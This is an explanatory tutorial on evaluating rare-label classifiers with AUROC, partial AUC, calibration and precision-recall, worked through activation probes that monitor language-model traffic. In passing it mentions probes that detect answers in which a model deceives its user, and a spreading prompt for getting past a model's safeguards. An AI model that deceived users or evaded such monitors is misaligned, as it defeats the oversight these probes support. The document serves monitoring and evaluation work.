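# Evaluating classifiers on rare labels with AUROC and calibration, with activation probes as the application

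## Classifier scores, rare labels and activation probes

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, such as spam and ordinary mail, or harmful and harmless requests. Most classifiers compute a score for each case, which should be higher when the case is more likely to have the property being detected, and then compare that score with a cut-off. Judging the result is fairly easy when both classes are common. When one class is rare, a classifier can be right about nearly every case and still raise many more false alarms than correct ones.

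Developers of large language models now face this problem when they search millions of ordinary requests and answers for the few requests that seek help with a cyberattack, or the few answers in which a model deceives its user. One of their tools is the activation probe, a small classifier that takes the language model's internal states as input. Evaluators disagree about how to judge probes. Many measure how well a probe ranks positives above negatives, usually with the AUROC (the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative). Others prefer precision and recall, check whether the probe's probabilities are accurate, or measure the consequences of the decisions based on them. All of these measures use the same scores and outcomes.

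### From a score to four outcomes

A case is positive if it has the property being detected and negative if it does not. The classifier flags every case that scores above the threshold. A flagged case is a true positive if it is actually positive and a false positive if it is not. An unflagged case is a false negative if it is actually positive and a true negative if it is not. The confusion matrix is the two-by-two table of these four counts.

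One of the oldest examples comes from weather forecasting. In the spring of 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast, district by district, whether conditions favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results into one table:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
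| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Four rates follow from the counts:

- Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of positives among all cases: 51 of 2,803, or 1.8%.
- The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of positives that the classifier flags: 28 of 51, or 55%.
- The false positive rate (FPR), or false-alarm rate, is the share of negatives that it flags: 72 of 2,752, or 2.6%.
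- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive: 28 of 100, or 28%.

TPR uses only the positives and FPR only the negatives, so neither changes merely because positives become rarer. Precision uses both, so it does change. The terms "false alarm ratio" and "false-alarm rate" are easy to confuse. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, gives Finley a false alarm ratio of 72%, which is one minus precision. The false-alarm rate, or FPR, for the same forecasts is 2.6%.

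Finley issued yes-or-no forecasts, so his table is fixed. A classifier that outputs a score has a table for each threshold, and each threshold gives one operating point. Raising the threshold never increases TPR or FPR.

### Why accuracy fails on rare labels

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right. Finley's tornado forecasts were 96.6% accurate. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have scored 98.2%. Murphy recounts that Gilbert traced the fallacy to the assumption that predicting a tornado and predicting no tornado are equally difficult, when tornadoes are very rare.

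Finley's tornado warnings were much better than chance: 28 of the 100 coincided with a tornado, compared with about two expected from random warnings. Yet his accuracy was lower than if he had never predicted a tornado. A classifier that flags nothing makes one error per positive case. Flagging a case removes an error if the case is positive and adds one if it is negative, so a classifier is more accurate than flagging nothing only if more than half of the cases it flags are positive. That standard is very demanding for a rare label, and often irrelevant, because a missed tornado and a needless warning do different amounts of harm.

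Later in 1884 the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a measure that amounts to TPR minus FPR. Anyone who never forecasts a tornado scores zero on it, while Finley scores 0.52.

### How an activation probe works

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes as a way to study neural networks. They fitted a separate linear classifier to the features at each layer of an image-recognition network, without changing the network. They wanted to see how separable the classes became from layer to layer. Researchers later began using probes as alarms, but they still build them in much the same way.

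A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state or activation. To build a probe, researchers pick one layer and record its hidden states. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences. They used layer 31 of 80 in Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B, where each hidden state has 8,192 numbers. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) also used a layer from the middle of Google's model.

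Texts differ in length, but the probe must produce one score for each text, so it has to **pool over tokens**. The simplest method is to average the hidden states over all tokens. Others use only the last token, take the highest score of any token, or learn how much weight to give each token (an attention probe). McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging and learned weighting did best on their task and that the last token did consistently poorly, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on all of it. Taking the maximum can let one odd token determine the score. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on defences against prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, gives this as the reason for averaging scores over a sliding window of consecutive tokens. Long inputs need more elaborate designs.

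A logistic regression probe multiplies each number in the pooled vector x by a weight, then adds the products and a constant b to get a score s = w·x + b. The logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. Training chooses the weights that minimise the cross-entropy on labelled examples. The penalty is −log p for a positive and −log(1 − p) for a negative, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. The labelled sets can be small. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) used 400 posts from one dataset and 600 from another, with last-token activations and an extra penalty on large weights. The extra penalty reduces overfitting, which is a real risk when a probe has thousands of weights and a few hundred examples.

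The language model processes each new request as usual. The probe computes the score s from the activations of that same forward pass, and the system acts if s is above the threshold.

Probes are attractive mainly because they reuse the forward pass in this way. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every interaction with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of serving the original model. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that an averaging probe on Llama-3.3-70B needs about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token, against some 16 billion for a separate monitor with 8 billion parameters. This comparison assumes that the operator already runs the large model and can read its activations. It also covers only computation, and the largest prompted monitors still ranked cases better than the probes did. But *Activation Monitoring*, a workshop paper, reports that simple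 probes were competitive with strong text classifiers and that the two made uncorrelated errors, which is a reason to run both.

Probes fail in recognisable ways, such as depending too heavily on a single word. McKenzie and colleagues wrote a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit. Their probe classified it as high-stakes, but not when the word "emergency" was removed.

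### The example probe

The measures are easier to compare using an invented probe that scores requests to a language model, with each request counted as one case. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 for benign requests and 2.5 for harmful ones. Of 1,000,000 requests, 1,000 are harmful, a prevalence of 0.1%.

Let the threshold be 1.25, halfway between the two means. The expected counts are then:

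| | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 894 | 105,544 | 106,438 |
| Not flagged | 106 | 893,456 | 893,562 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The TPR is 89.4% and the FPR is 10.6%. Precision is 0.84%, so a reviewer would open about 119 flagged requests to find one harmful one. Accuracy is 89.4%, while a system that never flagged anything would reach 99.9%.

Choosing the threshold to maximise accuracy would be worse, because the probe would miss more than nine in ten harmful requests. Accuracy peaks at a threshold of about 4.01, where the probe flags 65 of the 1,000 harmful requests and 30 benign ones. At that threshold, it classifies 35 more requests per million correctly than a rule that flags nothing.

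Real scores don't follow two normal curves as neatly as the example probe's scores do. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on an independent set of prompts, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. A single normal curve for benign prompts would not capture such a cluster. The example probe is therefore a favourable case in this respect, because its false alarms come only from the label's rarity and the overlap between the two curves.

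### Balanced tests and unbalanced traffic

Suppose an evaluator tests the same probe on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign requests. At the threshold of 1.25, it flags 894 harmful requests and 106 benign ones, so its precision is 89%. In the table above, the same probe had a precision below 1%.

Balanced test sets are common. McKenzie and colleagues subsampled their evaluation sets to half high-stakes and half low-stakes cases. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, did the same, although they study cases where examples of misbehaviour are scarce and ordinary examples are abundant. They say a balanced test set keeps the imbalance of the training data from skewing the two metrics they report, AUROC and recall at a 1% FPR.

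Both metrics have the same expected value at any mix of classes, because each depends only on how scores are distributed within the positives and within the negatives. Balancing the classes reduces the number of examples needed for a good estimate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about five of the first kind and one of the second, too few to measure a TPR. Evaluators therefore collect positives wherever they can find them and add a similar number of negatives.

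A test set with few negatives cannot measure a low FPR precisely. The smallest test set used by McKenzie and colleagues has 86 medical dialogues, about 43 of them negative, so a 1% FPR corresponds to less than half a case. Selecting examples can also make a test easier or harder than live traffic. McKenzie and colleagues discarded examples whose stakes were ambiguous, which probably made the task easier. OpenAI chose its test conversations for their difficulty and warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Correcting for prevalence cannot undo either choice, because the selection changed the mix of cases within each class.

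### Ordering cases and stating probabilities

The logistic function converts every score to a value between 0 and 1, which can be read as a probability if the classifier is calibrated. For example, about 20% of the cases given a value of 0.2 should be positive. Ranking quality depends only on whether positives tend to score above negatives.

A classifier can have a high AUROC or good calibration without the other. Squaring all of a classifier's outputs, so that 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.1 becomes 0.01, keeps every pair of cases in the same order. The AUROC is unchanged, but probabilities that were right before are now too low. A classifier that gives every request in the example traffic a probability of 0.1% is perfectly calibrated, since 0.1% of them are harmful, but it can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

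Training on balanced data can make a classifier's probabilities far too high for a rare label, even though its ranking is as good as before. If a developer fits a logistic regression to equal numbers of harmful and benign scores from the example probe, a score of 1.25 becomes a probability of 50% and a score of 2.5 becomes 96%. In the example traffic, harmful requests make up only 0.1% of those that score 1.25 and 2.2% of those that score 2.5. Reweighting has the same effect as balancing. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained their linear probes with a setting that gives both classes equal total weight, however many examples each has. This doesn't harm the metrics they report, but the outputs would be badly misleading as probabilities in live traffic.

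Probabilities can also be miscalibrated when the test set is balanced. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 on balanced test sets, but their predicted probabilities were mostly lower than the frequency of high-stakes cases, as judged by the language model that supplied the labels. The researchers therefore chose the cases nearest the median score, instead of those nearest 0.5, when they selected uncertain cases for a more compute-intensive monitor.

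A fixed threshold doesn't require full calibration, but it requires more than good ranking, because the scores must not shift after the operator sets it. Suppose an update to the language model adds 0.5 to every score of the example probe. The AUROC stays the same, but the FPR at a threshold of 1.25 rises from 10.6% to 22.7%, and false alarms rise from about 105,500 to 226,400. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports this pattern in real probes. After harmless model updates, their false positive rate at a frozen threshold changed while the AUROC changed little. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that an operator deploys a score together with a pooling rule and a threshold, and an AUROC describes only how the score ranks.

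## The case for the area under the ROC curve

The AUROC measures only ranking, which its defenders see as a strength. When researchers first test a probe, they can compute its AUROC even if they don't yet know how rare harmful requests will be in live traffic, how many flagged requests the reviewers can read, or how much harm a missed request would do.

### Building the curve from ten cases

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. Suppose a probe weaker than the example probe scores ten requests, four harmful and six benign. The table lists them from highest score to lowest. Each row gives the two rates when the threshold is just below that row's score.

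| Score | Request | TPR | FPR | Benign requests ranked lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Harmful | 1/4 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.90 | Harmful | 2/4 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.80 | Benign | 2/4 | 1/6 | |
| 0.70 | Harmful | 3/4 | 1/6 | 5 |
| 0.60 | Benign | 3/4 | 2/6 | |
| 0.55 | Benign | 3/4 | 3/6 | |
| 0.40 | Harmful | 4/4 | 3/6 | 3 |
| 0.30 | Benign | 4/4 | 4/6 | |
| 0.20 | Benign | 4/4 | 5/6 | |
| 0.10 | Benign | 4/4 | 6/6 | |

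The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the probe flags nothing. Each harmful request moves it up by 1/4 and each benign request moves it right by 1/6, until it reaches the top right corner, where the probe flags everything. The area under the curve consists of six columns, one for each benign request, each 1/6 wide. Their heights are 2/4, 3/4, 3/4, 1, 1 and 1, so the area is 5/6, or 0.833.

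Pairing every harmful request with every benign one gives 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The last column of the table shows that the harmful request has the higher score in 6 + 6 + 5 + 3 = 20 of them, and 20/24 is also 0.833. The two calculations must agree because the height of the column under the curve for each benign request is the share of harmful requests that score above it. Adding up the areas of these columns therefore gives the share of pairs that are correctly ordered. Statisticians call the number of correctly ordered pairs the Mann-Whitney statistic (or the Wilcoxon statistic) and use it to test whether values in one group tend to be larger than values in another.

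A tied pair counts as half. If the harmful request at 0.70 had scored 0.60, the same as a benign one, no threshold could separate the two, and the curve would rise diagonally across that column. The column's average height would be 5/8 instead of 3/4, the pair count would be 19.5 instead of 20, and both methods would give 0.8125. The same rule covers classifiers that output only yes or no. Finley's tornado forecasts give a single point, with a TPR of 55% and an FPR of 2.6%. The area under the straight lines from that point to the two corners is 0.76.

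### From radar to machine learning

Engineers developed the ROC curve during the Second World War to measure how well radar operators could tell aircraft from noise. Psychologists took it up in the 1950s to study how people detect faint signals, and radiologists later used it to compare imaging systems. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, noted that the radiological literature had no full account of what the area under the curve meant. They drew on signal detection theory to explain that the area equals the probability that an observer shown two stimuli, one with a signal and one without, correctly identifies which is which.

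In Hanley and McNeil's worked example, one reader rated CT images from 109 patients on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. There were 58 normal and 51 abnormal patients, which makes 2,958 pairs of one normal and one abnormal patient. The reader rated the abnormal patient higher in 2,487 pairs and gave both patients the same rating in 310. Counting each tie as half gives an area of 0.893. This calculation needs no assumption about the shape of the two score distributions.

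Hanley and McNeil also noted that the area expresses a system's potential to discriminate and leaves out the real mix of healthy and diseased patients and the relative seriousness of the two kinds of error. They thought it important to keep these matters separate from discrimination, so that a judgement about the instrument does not depend on a decision about how to use it. Critics dispute whether the area is really neutral about the relative seriousness of errors. Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, investigated the area as a performance measure for machine-learning algorithms.

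### Why the class ratio makes no difference

If each benign request in the ten-case list is entered three times, the ROC curve stays the same. Each benign request now moves the curve right by only 1/18, but there are three of them at each score, so the curve passes through the same corners. The probe orders 60 of 72 pairs correctly, and the area is still 0.833. Precision at a threshold of 0.65 falls from 75% to 50%, because the probe now flags three harmful requests and three benign ones, where before it flagged three and one. Schrynemackers, Küffner and Geurts (2013), in *On protocols and measures for the validation of supervised methods*, also tripled the negatives in an example list of scores and got an identical ROC curve, while the curve of precision against recall fell.

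For the example probe, the AUROC follows directly from the two normal curves. The difference between a random harmful score and a random benign one is normally distributed, with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ(2.5/√2) = 0.961

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula does not include prevalence, so the probe's AUROC is 0.961 both on the balanced test and in the example traffic, however much its precision differs between the two.

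The chance level of AUROC is fixed for the same reason. Random scores rank a harmful request above a benign one half the time, so their AUROC is 0.5 on any test set. The chance level of AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, equals the prevalence, which is 0.5 on a balanced test set and 0.001 in the example traffic. Schrynemackers and colleagues conclude that AUPRC values from data sets with very different class ratios can't really be compared. AUROC doesn't have this problem, so its values can be compared between a test set with 5% positives and one with 50%.

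Immunologists face the same question when they search for the few parts of a protein that bind to something. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) dispute the common claim that ROC curves overstate performance when positives are rare. They simulated three classifiers on test sets of 10,000 cases. The negative scores came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The positive scores had the same spread but means of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, giving AUROCs of 0.64, 0.76 and 0.86. They tested each classifier at positive-to-negative ratios of 1:1, 1:9 and 1:99, and repeated every simulation 1,000 times.

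Each classifier's median AUROC was the same at all three class ratios. The AUPRC fell steeply as positives became rarer, although the classifiers had not changed. Three corrections to the AUPRC failed to remove the effect of the class ratio: subtracting the chance level, dividing by the chance level, and rescaling between chance and a perfect score. They failed because the size of the effect depends on the classifier as well as the ratio.

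They also object to the idea that a ROC curve hides poor precision. If there are k negatives for every positive, then

precision = TPR / (TPR + k × FPR)

so anyone who knows the class ratio can work out the precision at any point on the curve. At one such point in their simulations, precision was 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99. In their view the classifier is equally good in both cases and only the data set differs.

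Richardson and colleagues drew the negatives in their simulation from the same distribution at every class ratio. AUROC depends only on the distributions within each class, so the result was almost guaranteed. They chose this design to separate the effect of class ratio from that of difficulty, and it shows only that rarity alone does not inflate AUROC. An operator who has to read the flagged requests may still care more about the precision in her own traffic than about a property of the classifier that doesn't depend on the class ratio.

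### When the cases within a class change

The invariance holds only if the mix of cases within each class stays the same when prevalence changes. Statisticians call a change in prevalence that meets this condition label shift. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, discuss when such shifts are realistic. Webb and Ting had argued that the condition would rarely hold, using the example of a golfer who plays when the weather is pleasant and she has no other commitments. Suppose a classifier predicts golf from the weather alone. If pleasant days become more common, the golfer plays more often, but a larger share of the days when she doesn't play are also pleasant, so the classifier's FPR rises along with the prevalence.

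Fawcett and Flach accept this for cases in which the observed features cause the label, but they reply that the label often causes the features. During an epidemic more people are infected, but unless the organism mutates, an infected person has much the same symptoms as before. A diagnostic test then keeps its TPR and FPR as the disease spreads. They add that the ROC curve is useful when nobody knows the class ratio in advance, because the researcher can collect positives and negatives separately and study the classifier over the full range of ratios.

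Their third example, mobile phone fraud, is closer to a probe's situation. The fraud causes the suspicious calls, so the causal direction is the favourable one, but legitimate customers include business users, teenagers and people who keep a phone only for emergencies. If one of these groups grows faster than the others, the average behaviour of legitimate customers changes, and the FPR may change with it. Requests to a language model are just as mixed. If a ready-made prompt for getting past a model's safeguards spreads online, harmful requests become more common and a larger share of them use that prompt. The AUROC then rises or falls depending on how well the probe detects it.

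The choice of negatives can also raise an AUROC without improving the classifier. If we add six benign requests to the ten-case list, all scoring below 0.10, the probe ranks all 24 new pairs correctly. That brings the total to 44 of 48 and raises the AUROC from 0.833 to 0.917, although the probe still makes the same mistakes at the top of the ranking.

Richardson and colleagues demonstrated this on real data with Paragraph, a published model that predicts which positions in an antibody bind to its target. Between a quarter and a third of the positions in their test set did. Adding or removing negatives at random changed the AUPRC but not the AUROC. Adding copies of the lowest-scoring negative changed the AUROC but not the AUPRC. They suspect that some earlier studies blamed rarity for high AUROCs that easy negatives had caused. In ecology, for example, enlarging the map for a species model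 mostly adds places where the species obviously doesn't live.

AUROCs measured at different class ratios are comparable only if the negatives are about equally hard. A probe will score higher when the negatives are recipes and holiday plans than when they are questions from security professionals, even if both test sets are balanced.

### Partial AUC

Most of the ROC curve describes thresholds that no operator would use. In the example traffic, an FPR of 50% means about half a million false alarms per million requests, yet half of the area lies to the right of that point. Schrynemackers and colleagues similarly observe that only the bottom left part of the curve is of interest if positives will be very rare in use.

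A partial AUC is the area under the curve up to a chosen FPR. The raw number is awkward to read because even a perfect classifier can't score more than the FPR limit f. Richardson and colleagues therefore used a correction by the statistician Donna McClish, which puts chance back at 0.5 and perfection at 1. If A is the raw partial area, the corrected value is

½ × [1 + (A − f²/2) / (f − f²/2)]

where f²/2 is the area that random scores would earn. For the example probe, this gives:

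| FPR limit | Average TPR up to the limit | Corrected partial AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (full curve) | 96% | 0.96 |
| 10% | 76% | 0.87 |
| 1% | 44% | 0.72 |

In the antibody study, the partial AUC showed a larger difference between classifiers than the full AUROC did. The developers of Paragraph had reported that it beat a simple baseline, which used only how often each position binds in the training data, on AUPRC but not on AUROC. When Richardson and colleagues repeated the comparison, Paragraph's AUROC was 0.89 and the baseline's was 0.87, while the AUPRCs were 0.74 and 0.65. Class imbalance had not hidden Paragraph's advantage from the AUROC, which was the same after they balanced the classes. The advantage was concentrated at the top of the ranking, and up to an FPR of 10% the difference in partial AUC was 0.07. Richardson and colleagues also simulated two classifiers with crossing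 ROC curves and equal full areas, and their partial AUCs differed at every class ratio.

The partial AUC is thus still unaffected by prevalence, and it concentrates on the useful thresholds. It is less simple than the AUROC because somebody has to choose the limit. Richardson and colleagues used 10%, the convention in their field, and recommend changing the limit only by factors of ten so that results remain comparable. But a 10% limit can be far too loose. They describe a researcher who can test only 100 of 100,000 antibodies, and suggest choosing the model by its partial AUC up to 10%. That range includes thresholds that would select nearly 10,000 negatives. For the example traffic, even the 1% limit allows 9,990 false alarms for 1,000 harmful requests.

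Low limits on the false positive rate also require many negatives. If the test set has 1,000 benign requests, only the ten that score highest affect the partial AUC up to a 1% false positive rate.

### Few positives make the area uncertain

The expected AUROC doesn't depend on the class ratio, but an estimate from a finite test set also depends on which cases happened to be in it. Hanley and McNeil gave a formula for its standard error. With an area A, P positives and N negatives,

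SE² = [A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (P × N)

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both score above one random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive scores above two random negatives. Both depend on the score distributions, but Hanley and McNeil found that the exact shape matters little. They recommend the approximations Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A), which slightly overstate the error for areas of 0.8 or more. At an AUROC of 0.96, close to the example probe's, the results are:

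| Positives | Negatives | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.020 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 0.019 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.006 |

Increasing the negatives from 50 to 5,000 barely reduces the error. The second and third test sets both contain 250,000 pairs, but the error is three times as large in the second because all of its pairs draw on the same 50 positives. A few unusually easy or hard positives can therefore affect thousands of comparisons. Once negatives are plentiful, the error is close to √((Q₂ − A²)/P), and only more positives can reduce it.

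With 50 positives and 5,000 negatives, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.92 to 0.998. This interval is symmetric, although estimates near 1 have more room to fall than to rise. By Hanley and McNeil's rule of thumb, the test set is slightly too small for a symmetric interval. McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on medical dialogues with about 43 cases in each class, which would give a standard error of 0.022 at the same AUROC.

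The simulation by Richardson and colleagues has the same limitation, although it doesn't show in their medians. At a ratio of 1:99, a test set of 10,000 contains only 100 positives. For the best of their three classifiers, the formula gives a standard error of 0.024 at that ratio and 0.004 at 1:1. At a fixed test size, a rare label makes any single estimate of the AUROC much less reliable, but doesn't bias it.

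This matters most when researchers compare two good probes. Hanley and McNeil calculate that each probe needs 457 positives and 457 negatives for a one-sided test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between areas of 0.95 and 0.975. Their figure assumes that each probe gets its own test cases. Researchers can usually run both probes on the same requests, and this paired comparison needs fewer cases because a request that is hard for one probe is often hard for the other.

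## The case for precision and recall

Precision measures how likely a flagged request is to be harmful, which is what a reviewer wants to know when opening one. Defenders of AUROC object that precision depends on the traffic as well as the classifier, but advocates of precision answer that the reviewer has to work with the traffic as it is.

### How prevalence enters

Let π be the prevalence. Flagged positives make up a share π × TPR of all cases, and flagged negatives a share (1 − π) × FPR. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

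precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

The example probe has an FPR of 1% at a threshold of 2.33, where its TPR is 57%. Per million requests, the formula gives:

| Prevalence | Harmful requests flagged | Benign requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 284,465 | 5,000 | 98% |
| One in a hundred | 5,689 | 9,900 | 36% |
| One in a thousand | 569 | 9,990 | 5.4% |

The same rule is easier to use with odds, the ratio of positives to negatives:

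odds among flagged cases = odds among all cases × TPR / FPR

At this threshold TPR/FPR is 57, so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 57. In the example traffic, the odds rise from 1:999 to 57:999, which is a precision of 5.4%. A higher TPR would help little, since even a probe that caught every harmful request at a 1% FPR would have a precision of only 9.1%.

TPR/FPR must reach 999 for half of the flags to be correct. The example probe reaches this ratio at a threshold of about 3.67. At that threshold, it flags 121 harmful requests and 121 benign ones, and misses 88% of the harmful requests.

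### The precision-recall curve

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for every threshold. Four points on the example probe's curve in the example traffic are:

| Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 10.6% | 0.84% |
| 57% | 1% | 5.4% |
| 28% | 0.1% | 22% |
| 12% | 0.012% | 50% |

Random scores would give a flat line at the prevalence, because requests picked at random are harmful as often as requests in general. AUPRC is the precision averaged over all levels of recall. The example probe's AUPRC is 0.96 when half the requests are harmful, 0.48 when one in a hundred is, and 0.18 when one in a thousand is. Its AUROC is 0.961 in all three cases.

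On a finite test set, researchers usually estimate the area by average precision, the mean of the precision values at each positive in the ranking. In the ten-case list, the harmful requests are in places 1, 2, 4 and 7, so the average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 4/7)/4 = 0.830. It is close to the AUROC of 0.833 only by coincidence. Tripling the benign requests, which left the AUROC unchanged, lowers the average precision to 0.70.

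Joining the points of a precision-recall curve with straight lines overstates the area under it. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, give an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. At one threshold a classifier flags 5 positives and 5 negatives, and at the next it flags 10 positives and 30 negatives. Flagging a random subset of the cases between the two thresholds adds, on average, five negatives for each positive, so at 6 positives the classifier also flags 10 negatives and its precision is 0.375. A straight line gives 0.45 at the same recall. The error can be large when the points are far apart. With 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, a curve built from a single point at 2% recall and perfect precision has an area of 0.031, but drawing straight lines from that point to the two ends of the curve gives 0.50.

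Average precision avoids this by adding up steps instead of sloping segments. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) gives that reason for using it, but the journal version, *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, describes its average precision as a trapezoidal integral, which is the straight-line method. Anyone comparing published AUPRCs should check how each was calculated.

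The prevalence of the test set also sets a floor. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, calculated the AUPRC of the worst possible ranking, with every negative above every positive:

minimum AUPRC = 1 + (1 − π) × ln(1 − π) / π

The lowest possible AUPRC is 0.005 when 1% of cases are positive and 0.31 when half are. Discarding negatives until the classes balance, when 1% are positive to begin with, therefore raises the minimum by about 0.3 without changing the model. Boyd and colleagues note that an AUPRC of 0.4 is worse than guessing on a task with 50% positives and reasonably high on one with 5%. They propose rescaling AUPRC so that its minimum becomes 0 and its maximum stays 1, which they say reduces the effect of prevalence without removing it. Richardson and colleagues also tried to correct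 AUPRC, but their attempts failed.

### The argument from false alarms

Davis and Goadrich's case for precision starts with the denominator of the FPR, which is the number of negatives. When negatives vastly outnumber positives, a large change in the number of false positives changes the FPR only slightly. Two classifiers can then have ROC curves that look equally close to perfect but precision-recall curves that are far apart. In the example traffic, lowering the FPR from 1% to 0.1% moves the operating point by less than a hundredth of the width of a ROC plot but spares the reviewers about 9,000 false alarms.

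*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) uses samples of 20 cases to show how precision depends on class balance. A classifier has a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4. With ten positives and ten negatives, it flags six positives and four negatives, for a precision of 0.60. With five positives and 15 negatives, it flags three positives and six negatives, and precision drops to 0.33. TPR, FPR and accuracy are the same in both samples.

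Their simulation also compares classifiers. They drew scores for 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives, and repeated this 1,000 times. Two of the simulated classifiers have the same AUROC, 0.8, but one ranks more of its positives at the very top ("good early retrieval") than the other ("poor early retrieval"). At 50% recall, the classifier with poor early retrieval correctly flags 500 positives. It also wrongly flags 160 negatives in the balanced data and 1,600 in the imbalanced data, so its precision falls from about 75% to 25%.

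The score distributions that Saito and Rehmsmeier chose also determine what happens at other levels of recall. With 10,000 negatives, the expected results are:

| Recall | False positives, good early retrieval | False positives, poor early retrieval | Precision, good / poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 260 | 99% / 28% |
| 50% | 625 | 1,591 | 44% / 24% |
| 90% | 6,561 | 4,377 | 12% / 17% |

An operator who can follow up only a few cases should choose the first classifier, which has the higher AUPRC but not the higher AUROC. AUPRC is misleading, however, for an operator who must catch 90% of positives, because she should choose the second.

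Saito and Rehmsmeier also re-examined five tools that search genomes for microRNA genes. On a test set with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, with an AUPRC of 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but a higher AUPRC, 0.106. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe the precision of every tool except MiRFinder as close to random. This understates RNAmicro's precision, because its AUPRC is more than six times the chance level of 0.008, though most of the genes it proposed would still be wrong.

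Another advantage of precision and recall is that neither uses the true negatives. Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, describe precision-recall analysis as suited to tasks where true negatives add no value. Adding the six easy benign requests to the ten-case list raised its AUROC but leaves its average precision at 0.830, because none of them ranks above a harmful request. An evaluator therefore can't improve a probe's AUPRC by padding the test set with easy benign requests, such as those for recipes.

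In *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, Ventura, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) conclude that AUROC alone is insufficient when classes are imbalanced. They trained models on records of 17,018 patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in Brazil. The model that predicted kidney replacement therapy, which 9.5% of patients needed, had an AUROC of 0.928, but at a probability threshold of 0.5 its precision was 0.54 and its recall 0.37. The model that predicted death, which occurred in 18% of patients, had an AUROC of 0.945, and its precision and recall were both near 0.72.

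The conclusion is sound, but much of the low recall comes from the threshold. The kidney model's figures imply an FPR of about 3%, so a lower threshold would have found more patients but raised more false alarms. Ventura and colleagues got much the same effect by rebalancing the training data. Recall rose, precision fell and the AUROC hardly moved, as happens when a classifier's ROC curve stays roughly the same and its operating point moves along it.

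### Which ranking errors each area rewards

None of this establishes that AUPRC is the better number for choosing between models. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, set out to refute that widespread belief. Their first theorem writes both areas as averages over the positives, with each positive's score taken in turn as the threshold:

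AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR / share of all cases flagged)

The ten-case list shows the two formulas at work:

| Score of harmful request | FPR | Share flagged | FPR / share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 1/10 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 2/10 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 1/6 | 4/10 | 0.417 |
| 0.40 | 3/6 | 7/10 | 0.714 |

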